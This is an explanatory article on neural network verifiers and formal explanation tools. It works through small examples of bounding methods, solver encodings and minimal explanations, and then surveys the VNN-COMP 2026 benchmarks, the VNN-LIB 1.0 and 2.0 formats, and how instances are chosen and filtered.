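# Benchmarks for neural network verifiers and formal explanation tools

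## What verifiers and formal explainers compute

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates the property. A formal explainer takes a single prediction and returns a set of input features that provably suffices for it. As long as those features keep their values, changing the others within an allowed range cannot alter the prediction. Both tools come from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that programs behave as intended. Ordinary testing runs a network on many inputs and counts the errors, but it doesn't show what happens on untested inputs. Verifiers and formal explainers cover every input in a region, but they take more computing time.

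Researchers compare these tools on benchmarks, which are sets of related test problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define each test problem, or instance, as a network, a property and a time limit.

### Verification queries and local robustness

A classifier is a function f that takes n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so a verifier can skip this step.

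A verification query specifies a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes this as an implication: if x is in an input set X, then the network's output f(x) is in an output set Y. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions. X would contain the situations in which another aircraft approaches from the left, and Y the outputs that turn the steered aircraft right.

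Most work concerns a more generic property, local robustness, which makes sense for any classifier. Take an input x that the network assigns to class k. Let Ω(x) contain every input x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The network is locally robust at x if the logit margin stays positive throughout:

for every x′ in Ω(x):  min over j ≠ k of [ fₖ(x′) − fⱼ(x′) ] > 0

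*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) illustrates this with an image of a handwritten 7 and ε = 0.05. Each pixel's value may change by up to 0.05, independently of the others, and the logit for 7 must exceed the other nine on every resulting image. The query covers only the neighbourhood of that one image. It also doesn't check whether the original label was right, and a network can give the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood.

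A verifier returns one of three results: the property holds, the property fails on a specific counterexample, or the verifier could not determine which. Competition files describe the counterexample rather than the property, so "sat" means that a counterexample exists and "unsat" means that the property holds.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, and some of them give up completeness for speed. However, the proofs usually concern networks that compute with real numbers, while actual networks round at every step. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks verified over the real numbers were not robust when their bit-level behaviour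 was taken into account.

### One small network, several proofs

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how verifiers differ. It uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones by zero:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1,  with x in [0, 1]

If y is a logit margin, the query is whether y > 0 for every x in the interval. This holds because y rises from 0.1 to 0.6 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and beyond that the second unit cancels any further growth.

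Abstract interpretation replaces exact sets of values with simpler sets that contain them, and passes the simpler sets through the network layer by layer. The simplest are intervals. Since x lies in [0, 1], so does ReLU(x). The input to the second unit, x − 0.5, lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [−0.5, 1], and adding 0.1 gives [−0.4, 1.1]. The lower end is below zero, so the bounds do not prove the property. They do not refute it either, because no input produces −0.4.

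The interval bounds become too loose at the subtraction. An output of −0.4 is impossible because it would need both ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x = 0, and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, which requires x = 1. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each value but not the relations between values. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for inputs in [0, 1].

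Richer shapes keep some of the relation. Zonotopes describe several values by linear expressions in shared variables, and linear bounds enclose each unit between straight lines. When the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative l to a positive u, its output satisfies

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The second unit has l = −0.5, u = 0.5 and z = x − 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x. The first unit returns x because x is never negative here. Therefore y ≥ x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1 ≥ 0.1, which proves the property in a single pass.

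The bounds are still loose, but in a different place. The zonotope rule for ReLU in Albarghouthi's textbook gives an upper bound of 0.85 on y, while the true maximum is 0.6. A verifier using this rule would therefore return "unknown" for the property y ≤ 0.7, although the property holds. General polyhedra give exactly 0.6 on this network, but the verifier then has to solve a linear program for each bound it needs.

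A verifier can also prove the property with plain intervals by splitting the input range, here at x = 0.5. On [0, 0.5] the second unit returns 0, so y lies in [0.1, 0.6]. On [0.5, 1] the first unit lies in [0.5, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so y lies in [0.1, 1.1]. The lower bound is 0.1 on both halves, which cover the whole range, so the property holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, stops if they settle the question, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats the process on each part. It also stops as soon as it finds a concrete input that violates the property. Verifiers can split the input range, as here, or split on whether a particular ReLU is active (passing its input through) or inactive (returning zero). Splitting on ReLUs turns an incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier, provided that the verifier handles each fully split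 piece exactly. But m undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ᵐ combinations, so a practical verifier needs bounds that settle most of them early.

Logic-based methods start from the other end. They translate the network and the question into constraints and pass these to a general solver: a SAT solver for true-or-false variables, an SMT solver for logic combined with arithmetic, or a mixed-integer solver for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The property goes in negated, so that the solver looks for a counterexample. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use an encoding that gives each ReLU a switch z and an auxiliary variable s. For b = ReLU(x − 0.5) it reads:

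x − 0.5 = b − s,  b ≥ 0,  s ≥ 0,  z in {0, 1}
if z = 1 then b ≤ 0;  if z = 0 then s ≤ 0

The first unit needs no switch on this region. The other constraints are the range 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the negated property, x − b + 0.1 ≤ 0. If z = 1, then b = 0 and the negated property becomes x ≤ −0.1, which is outside the range. If z = 0, then b = x − 0.5 and the left-hand side equals 0.6, which violates the constraint. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds, and the argument uses no approximation. If the query were whether y ≥ 0.2 everywhere, the solver could return the counterexample x = 0.05, where y = 0.15.

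The solver's two cases are the same two halves that branch and bound examined, and in practice the families often mix. Interval bounds can show in advance which units need no switch, and Albarghouthi recommends using them to shrink the solver's constraint problem. α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 entrants, runs linear bounds inside branch and bound and, for smaller networks, combines its bounds with a mixed-integer formulation. A comparison of "abstract interpretation" with "solvers" is therefore often a comparison of two mixtures, which complicates any claim that one approach has beaten the other.

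### Explanations as sets of fixed features

An explainer asks the same kind of question with some of the inputs held still. Let P be the property that the prediction stays the same. A set S of features is an abductive explanation of the prediction at x if

for every x′ in Ω(x):  if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then P(x′) holds

The set of all features is always an abductive explanation, so the goal is to find small ones. An explanation S is minimal if removing any single feature from S leaves a set that is no longer an explanation. It is minimum if |S| ≤ |T| for every abductive explanation T. Some papers call these "subset-minimal" and "cardinality-minimal" instead. Adding features to an explanation always gives another explanation, because fixing more inputs only shrinks the region to check. Therefore, if no single feature can be removed from S, no group of features can be removed either.

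Suppose a classifier has three inputs a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and predicts "positive" if 2a + b + c is at least 2. At the point (1, 1, 1) the sum is 4, so the prediction is positive. To test whether fixing a set of features guarantees this prediction, we set all the others to 0 and check whether the sum is still at least 2.

| Features fixed at 1 | Lowest possible sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
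| none | 0 | not an explanation |
| b | 1 | not an explanation |
| c | 1 | not an explanation |
| a | 2 | minimal and minimum |
| b, c | 2 | minimal |
| a, b | 3 | explanation, not minimal |
| a, c | 3 | explanation, not minimal |
| a, b, c | 4 | explanation, not minimal |

Both {a} and {b, c} are minimal explanations, but only {a} is minimum. A minimal explanation can thus be twice as large as the smallest one and share no features with it.

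### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal explanation is to start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time. Each attempt requires a verification query to check whether the prediction holds when the remaining features are fixed and all others are free. The explainer sends the query to an oracle, which can be any verifier or solver that can decide it. If the explainer tries the features in the order a, b, c, the run goes as follows.

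1. Free a, keeping b and c fixed. The lowest sum is 2, the prediction holds, and a leaves the set.
2. Free b as well, keeping only c. The sum can fall to 1, with counterexample (0, 0, 1), so b stays.
3. Free c instead, keeping only b. The sum can again fall to 1, with counterexample (0, 1, 0), so c stays.

The result is {b, c}, after three queries for three features. In the order c, b, a, the algorithm drops c and b, fails to drop a, and returns {a}. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with a give {b, c} and the other four give {a}. Traversal order matters on real data too. When Ignatiev and colleagues removed pixels from images of digits starting at the top left corner, the explanations were concentrated in the bottom part of the image. All were logically correct, but they gave a reader little idea of why the network predicted that digit.

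The queries also depend on one another. In the example, either a or b can safely vary alone, but if both vary, the sum can drop to 1. An explainer that tested each feature separately and then freed all those that passed would return a set that does not guarantee the prediction. Boumazouza and colleagues make this point in general form, and it is why the plain algorithm works through the features in sequence.

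Finding a minimum explanation requires a different search. The algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues use proposes the smallest set of features consistent with the counterexamples found so far, then checks it with the oracle. If the set fails, the features that changed in the new counterexample form a group, and every valid explanation must fix at least one of them. The next proposal must therefore include a feature from every group collected. On the three-input classifier, the empty set fails first and gives the group {a, b, c}. Then {b} fails and gives {a, c}, and {c} fails and gives {a, b}. Only a is in all three groups, so the algorithm proposes {a}, which the oracle confirms.

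This method can need exponentially many oracle calls, while deletion needs one per feature. Even on a small medical dataset on hepatitis, with 19 features, Ignatiev and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to find a minimal explanation with a mixed-integer solver and 2.89 seconds to find a minimum one. The minimum explanations averaged 9.4 features, compared with 11.4 for the minimal ones. On images of 784 pixels, using networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units, they found a minimal explanation in about 53 seconds but no minimum explanation within an hour. They concluded that the smaller sets were hardly worth the extra time, and most later work on neural networks has also settled for minimal explanations.

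### What an incomplete oracle does to an explanation

So far we have assumed an exact oracle. If the oracle is sound but incomplete, as one based on linear bounds would be, the explainer drops a feature only when the oracle proves that the remaining features are sufficient, and keeps it when the answer is "unknown". The final set is therefore still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

For example, suppose an oracle for the three-input classifier always gives a lower bound on the sum that is 0.5 too low when any feature is free. The explainer tests the features in the order a, b, c. Freeing a gives a true minimum of 2 but a bound of 1.5, so the explainer keeps a. Freeing b gives a true minimum of 3 and a bound of 2.5, so it drops b. Freeing c as well as b gives a true minimum of 2 but a bound of 1.5, so it keeps c. The explainer returns {a, c}, which guarantees the prediction, but c is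 superfluous, and the oracle's bound is too loose to prove that.

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the result of such a process as minimal relative to the verifier, which is a weaker property than exact minimality. When explainers are compared by output size, a larger set may therefore reflect a looser oracle, an unlucky feature order, or a prediction that really does depend on many features, and size alone cannot distinguish these causes. An unsound oracle would be worse, because a single false proof can lead the explainer to return a set that is small and wrong.

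### Why theory cannot rank the tools

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) traces the NP-completeness result to the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier. The complementary problem, deciding whether the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it remains so for networks only four units wide.

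*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests whether hard cases require weights that line up too neatly to occur in a trained network, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network perturbed this way, even with a single hidden layer. The theorem concerns the worst starting network an adversary could pick, and Soltanalian says that it does not show typical trained networks to be hard to verify.

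People who build solvers tend to give such complexity results little weight. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) argues that problems that are intractable in theory are rarely so in practice, and cites SAT solvers that routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that better algorithms and hardware have together made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. This is good reason not to treat NP-complete problems as hopeless, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, where the image experiments of 2018 ran out of time on networks with 20 hidden units.

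A user has to run the tools to learn which will work on a given model, because this cannot be predicted from the hardness theorems or the solvers' general record. Ignatiev and colleagues compared a mixed-integer solver with the best SMT solver they tried, using the same kind of NP-hard query on the same networks. They describe the mixed-integer solver as consistently faster, and on the *cleve* dataset, which has 13 features, it averaged 0.32 seconds per minimal explanation against the SMT solver's 3.32. But in their own table the SMT solver was faster on congressional voting records, which have 16 features, averaging 0.04 seconds against 0.13.

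## The verification problems in the public suites and the formats they share

The main public source of verification problems is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, teams submit verifiers, and the organisers run the verifiers on the benchmarks. For the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues count 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. A verifier that used its full time limit on every instance would run for 147.5 hours.

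### From borrowed networks to a yearly suite

Before the competition, researchers tested their verifiers on whatever earlier papers had released. These were usually small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other standard test was ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, whose ten properties come from the 2017 Reluplex paper. Results were hard to compare because two papers could use the same network but different images, perturbation radii and time limits.

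Several early competition benchmarks, such as MNIST_FC and Oval21, also used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These are no longer separate benchmarks in 2026, but ReluSplitter rewrites their instances into harder ones.

The VNN-COMP organisers have required common file formats for networks and properties since 2021. In 2022 they added a standard format for counterexamples and fully automated the evaluation (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition has had two scored tracks since 2024.

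The teams that enter verifiers vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2026 this put 24 benchmarks in the regular track and 6 in the extended one. Seven of the nine benchmarks from the 2025 extended track moved to the regular track, including VGG-16 and the traffic signs described below. The 2026 report's table of instance counts is a better guide to the tracks than its overview table, which still lists all seven as extended. The overview table's track column is identical to the one from 2025, and the table leaves out the five new benchmarks.

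At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks have a proposer who also entered a verifier in 2026, and seven of those come from the team behind α,β-CROWN, which won both tracks. A team is likely to propose problems that its own tool can read and has some chance of solving, so the suite may favour problems that existing tools handle well. This overlap doesn't show manipulation, since the files are public and rival teams vote on them.

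### What the networks are for

Most of the regular track consists of classifiers, as a grouping by task shows.

| Task of the network | Regular benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, CORA, Challenging Certified Training, VGG-16, traffic signs, malware, safeNLP, MetaRoom, distribution shift | 2,305 |
| Control | ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve | 338 |
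| Regression and system components | Collins RUL, NN4Sys, ml4acopf | 325 |
| None (artificial networks) | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench | 192 |
| Mixed (rewritten older instances) | ReluSplitter | 120 |
| Object detection | YOLO | 72 |
| Image generation | cGAN | 21 |

Classifiers account for 68% of the instances. Almost half of those come from safeNLP, whose networks are easy to load and among the smallest in the suite. A raw count of solved instances therefore depends heavily on this one benchmark.

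Nearly all the classification benchmarks test some form of local robustness, but over different kinds of region. ViT, which uses small vision transformers, lets every pixel value change by up to 1/255. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Each of the 5,376 pixel values can vary independently within the range it covers during the movement. The region therefore includes many images that no camera movement would produce, and a verifier may find a counterexample among them. The distribution-shift benchmark avoids this by placing an image generator in front of an MNIST classifier. The verifier varies the generator's inputs, which control how far the digit slants, and the classifier receives only images that the generator can make.

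Among the control benchmarks, ACAS Xu advises pilots and LinearizeNN steers a taxiing aircraft. LSNC-ReLU and cersyve concern certificates, functions that prove a controlled system stable or safe if they satisfy certain inequalities. A cersyve property must hold throughout a bounded state space, not only near chosen data points. LSNC-ReLU replaces a small drone's equations of motion with a ReLU network that approximates them. Verifiers therefore don't have to handle trigonometric functions, but a proof covers the approximation and not the original equations.

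The remaining application networks predict numbers. Collins RUL estimates how much useful life an aircraft component has left from a series of sensor readings. Some of its properties are robustness properties, some require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings change, and others require readings in certain ranges to give an estimate in a certain range. NN4Sys networks replace parts of computer systems. They predict where a database stores a record, how many rows a query will return, or which video quality to stream. ml4acopf networks predict settings for an electrical grid, and the properties limit how far those settings may violate the grid's physical and engineering constraints.

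### Six benchmarks in detail

The following benchmarks, all in the regular track in 2026, cover most of the range of network sizes. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have the same design and are treated as one benchmark below.

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Parameters per network | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 186 | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 200 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
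| TinyImageNet | 1 | 200 | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| safeNLP | 2 | 1,080 | 4,000 | 30 |
| Malware | 3 | 150 | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,096 |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 18 | 138 million | 150,528 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 45 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 |

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas a classifier picks the class with the highest. Experts wrote the properties by hand for whole ranges of flight situations, so they are not robustness queries around data points. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, which gives 180 instances, and properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each. Verifying them originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance.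 The set is also used outside the competition. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows users of its 2026 software how to verify all the properties.

**CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.** These benchmarks use ResNets, networks with skip connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output. The networks sort photographs into 100 and 200 classes respectively, and have 17 or 19 convolutional layers followed by two linear ones. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks in 2022 and cut the CIFAR-100 set from four networks to two for later use. Each instance gives a verifier 100 seconds to decide whether a network is robust around one test image. A filter first removes images that a basic bounding method can verify. The TinyImageNet description gives an image size of 64 × 64, or 12,288 colour values, but the overview table lists 9,408, which matches 56 ×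 56, so the networks probably take cropped images.

The **safeNLP** benchmark concerns text classification, but the verifier works only with sentence embeddings. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, which a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units then classifies. The proposers describe two such networks, one that recognises users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that deals with medical queries, but the table of instance counts lists only one. To build a region, the proposers alter a sentence in many ways, from adding typing errors to having another language model paraphrase it fully. They embed all the versions and take the smallest box that contains them. The property is that every point in the box receives the "positive" class.

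A proof for the box covers all the rewordings used to build it, but not a new paraphrase whose embedding falls outside, because neither the box nor the verifier describes how Sentence-BERT behaves. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, since it may not be the embedding of any sentence.

**Malware.** Ladner and colleagues received no description of this benchmark from its proposers. The competition files call it *malbeware*. It very likely derives from *Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which uses Malimg, an existing dataset of 9,339 greyscale images of malicious programs in which each pixel represents one byte. Robinette and colleagues resized the images to 64 × 64 and trained three networks to classify them into 25 malware families. The simplest network is a single linear layer with 4,096 × 25 weights and 25 offsets, or 102,425 parameters, which matches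 the smallest network in the competition.

Robinette and colleagues tested radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255. On one convolutional network, the share of pictures that the verifier nnenum proved robust fell from 94% at the smallest radius to 66% at the largest. They also question whether such perturbations mean anything for software. In a second experiment, they used tables of program features such as file size and entropy, and let features vary by 0.1% of their range. For the simplest network, the verifier NNV proved only 19% of the samples robust when all the features varied, but 96% when only continuous features and counts did. Many of the other features are yes-or-no facts or hashes, and no program could differ by 0.1% in one of those. nnenum produced the same two figures as NNV, so the choice of region mattered far more here than the choice of verifier.

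**VGG-16**, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the suite. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed it in 2022 to push verifiers towards larger networks. Some instances let a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. The single-pixel instances are much easier than you might expect from the network's size, because the input region has at most three dimensions (one per colour channel) and most of the computation is the same for every input in it. The benchmark has only 18 instances, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

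**Traffic signs.** These networks recognise German road signs in 43 classes. They are binarised, meaning that most or all of their weights, and the outputs of many units, can only be −1 or 1. They therefore need little enough memory and computation to run on a car's on-board computer. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, who proposed the benchmark, chose three images per network and five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The three networks give 45 instances, each with a 480-second time limit.

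Binarisation changes which methods work well. A ReLU's output changes gradually, but a binarised unit jumps from −1 to 1 as its input crosses zero. If the computed bounds on the input include zero, a bounding method can establish little more than that the output is between −1 and 1. A SAT solver can represent the same unit directly as a true-or-false variable. Logic-based methods should therefore do relatively well on binarised networks, but only 45 of 3,373 regular instances use such networks.

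### How an instance is written

For each instance, the organisers give the verifier a network file, a property file and a time limit. The network file uses ONNX, an open format that many machine-learning programs can read and write. An ONNX file stores a trained network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, together with the weights.

The property file uses VNN-LIB, a language based on the input language for SMT solvers. In version 1.0, names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and names beginning with Y for its outputs. The file lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet.

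Suppose a classifier has two inputs and three classes, and assigns the point (0.5, 0.2) to class 0. To ask whether it is robust there with ε = 0.1, we write:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.3))
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

The operator comes first, so `(>= X_0 0.4)` means X₀ ≥ 0.4. The first four lines confine the inputs to the region. Robustness requires class 0 to score higher than both other classes. The last line uses "or" because a counterexample needs only one of those classes to score at least as high as class 0. A common mistake is to write the desired property itself, that class 0 scores highest. A verifier would then return "sat" as soon as it found one correctly classified point.

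Take a simple network with outputs

Y₀ = ReLU(X₀),  Y₁ = ReLU(X₁),  Y₂ = ReLU(X₁ − X₀)

In the region above, Y₀ is at least 0.4, Y₁ is at most 0.3 and Y₂ is 0. No input meets all five conditions, so the answer is "unsat" and the network is robust. With ε = 0.2, the region grows to [0.3, 0.7] for X₀ and [0, 0.4] for X₁. The point (0.3, 0.4) now gives Y₀ = 0.3 and Y₁ = 0.4, so the verifier should return "sat" with this point.

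Real files have the same structure but are much longer. Robinette and colleagues needed a separate file for each combination of picture and radius, or 375 files for 125 pictures, and each file lists a range for each of the 4,096 pixels. Networks with matching inputs and outputs can share a file, so the 2026 suite has fewer property files (3,008) than instances (3,618).

### Properties that did not fit version 1.0

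Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input array and one output array. It works well for robustness around a point, but many properties relate an output to an input, or one network to another.

Suppose we want to prove that the one-input network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, satisfies y ≤ x + 0.1 for every x in [0, 1]. This bound on y depends on x. If a verifier accepts only separate conditions on the inputs and outputs, we can add a skip connection that carries x to the end of the network and a linear layer that computes z = y − x. The property then becomes z ≤ 0.1, which involves only an output.

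The proposers of LinearizeNN did this on a larger scale. They had approximated the taxiing controller by simple linear models, each valid in part of the input space, and wanted to prove that the network stays close to them. For input x and output y, the property has the form

Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U

where Ax + b is the linear model's output and L and U are the permitted errors. They added a skip connection so that the inputs would also appear among the outputs, then a linear layer to form the equation. The images from the aircraft's camera posed a separate problem, because it is hard to describe every view from a taxiway as ranges of pixel values. An image generator in front of the controller solves this. The combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that vary the surroundings.

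In ml4acopf, the constraints contain functions that VNN-LIB lacks. The first part of each network predicts grid settings using only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. The proposers attached a second part that uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to compute how badly those settings violate each constraint, so the property file only needs to set a limit on the violation. A verifier must still find bounds for all these functions, so a tool that handles only ReLU networks can't attempt the benchmark, even though the predictor is a ReLU network.

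NN4Sys involved a more drastic change. Some database indexes use a tree of networks in which the first network's output decides which network runs next. Verifiers had little support for this kind of switching, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. *NN4SysBench* says this version is about as hard to verify as the original, but a proof about the single network does not apply to the tree.

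Merging networks into one was the usual workaround for properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same one. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out two drawbacks. The verifier loses the information that two parts of the merged network are copies, so it cannot reuse one part's bounds for the other. The merged file is also not the one that runs in the finished product.

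Roy and colleagues also found more basic faults. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different languages. This may explain why accounts of its limits disagree. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues say it has the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0. In practice, proposers could rely only on what most verifiers accepted. Files also did not specify whether the verifier should treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers or as the rounded numbers that computers use.

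### What version 2.0 added

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia circulated a draft of version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard in July 2025. The final document followed that December (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), and VNN-COMP first used it in 2026. The language now has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues also wrote the definition in Agda, a program that checks proofs, to make sure its parts are consistent.

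A 2.0 file begins with its version number and then declares each network with the names, number types and sizes of its inputs and outputs. The conditions come last and still describe a counterexample. Because a file can now declare several networks, it can compare two runs directly. The following declarations and conditions ask whether the one-input network ever gives a smaller output for a larger input:

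```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,1])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= U[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

The `equal-to` line declares that f and g are the same model file, so anything the verifier proves about one also holds for the other. No pair of inputs meets the conditions, because the output of this network never falls as x grows. The `isomorphic-to` line is for two networks with the same structure but different weights. It suits questions such as whether a compressed network still gives nearly the same outputs as the original. Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to become much faster when they can share bounds this way, but report no measurements.

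The type `real` makes the rounding problem explicit but does not remove it. The verifier may reason about exact real numbers, so the result may not hold for the rounded network. An author who wants a stricter guarantee can declare a type such as `float32`, the 32-bit numbers that most networks use. This guarantee is hard to define because ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group has been preparing formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but there is no release date. Version 2.0 therefore leaves the meaning of each network operation to a separate definition, which can change with ONNX.

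Authors can now also declare several inputs and outputs of different kinds, or set conditions on values inside the network. They can write relations between inputs and outputs directly, so LinearizeNN would no longer need its skip connection. But the grammar still has only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so ml4acopf would need to keep its sines and cosines inside the network.

All 24 regular benchmarks came with both a 1.0 and a 2.0 version in 2026. Four benchmarks in the extended track exist only in version 2.0. Each has 50 instances, and Ladner and colleagues had no descriptions of them, but their names suggest which features they need:

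| Benchmark | Networks | Feature it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| isomorphic_acasxu | 50 | comparison of networks with the same structure and different weights |
| monotonic_acasxu | 31 | two runs of the same network |
| adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear | 1 | multiplication of variables in the conditions |
| smart_turn_multimodal | 1 | several inputs of different kinds |

Together they contain 200 of the 3,618 instances. On the other benchmarks, verifiers could fall back on the 1.0 file whenever they did not recognise a construct, so a good result in the regular track is weak evidence of support for the new features. The organisers aim to drop that option and move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

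## How problems are selected and kept hard enough

The proposer of a benchmark chooses its networks, inputs, regions and time limits, and each choice affects how many instances the tools can solve. Instances that every tool solves, or that none solves, don't help to rank the tools. VNN-COMP asks proposers to avoid both kinds, but Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, argue that many existing problems are now trivial and that tools often still can't solve the harder ones.

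### Networks, inputs and radii

Proposers either use an existing network, as with ACAS Xu and VGG-16, or train one. Training gives them more control over difficulty. For the ViT benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team trained vision transformers with only two or three layers. They also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed amounts after training. This makes the networks easier to verify but less like the transformers people use. The benchmark networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

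The proposer then draws test images, usually at random, and discards any that the network misclassifies. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues had the teams fix their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, so a team could tune its tool to a network but not to particular images. Tuning to the network can still matter a lot, since all 200 TinyImageNet instances use the same network.

The radius is harder to choose, because a value that suits one dataset can be useless on another. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested 79 networks from earlier papers on 100 images each, at first with a single radius of 0.012, about three brightness steps out of 255. On the main group of ReLU networks, three GPU-based verifiers together settled 2,308 of 2,500 MNIST instances and 2,364 of 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances. The property held in 94% of the settled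 MNIST instances, while 96% of the settled CIFAR-10 instances had counterexamples.

Using several radii per image spreads the difficulty, but not always evenly. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, no tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign instances, which use five radii per image. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, 34 in under six seconds. Eight of the nine unsolved instances fall at every fifth place in the list, which suggests that they have the smallest radius. Most of the benchmark therefore consists of instances that α,β-CROWN refuted quickly or that no tool solved.

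### What filters remove

Many proposers filter out instances that are too easy. The ViT filter first runs projected gradient descent, an attack that starts at a random point in the region and moves step by step towards a wrong answer without leaving the region. Each run takes 100 steps, with up to 1,000 restarts, and the filter drops the image if any run succeeds. It also drops images that a basic linear-bound method similar to CROWN can easily prove robust. The proposers then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each of the two networks.

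When a benchmark leaves out images that an attack or a simple method can already settle, the share of instances a tool solves is not the share of all images it can handle. Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples for 500 of 1,000 images and a simple method proves another 300 robust. A verifier that settles half of the remaining 200 scores 50% on the benchmark, but the three methods together settle 90% of the original images.

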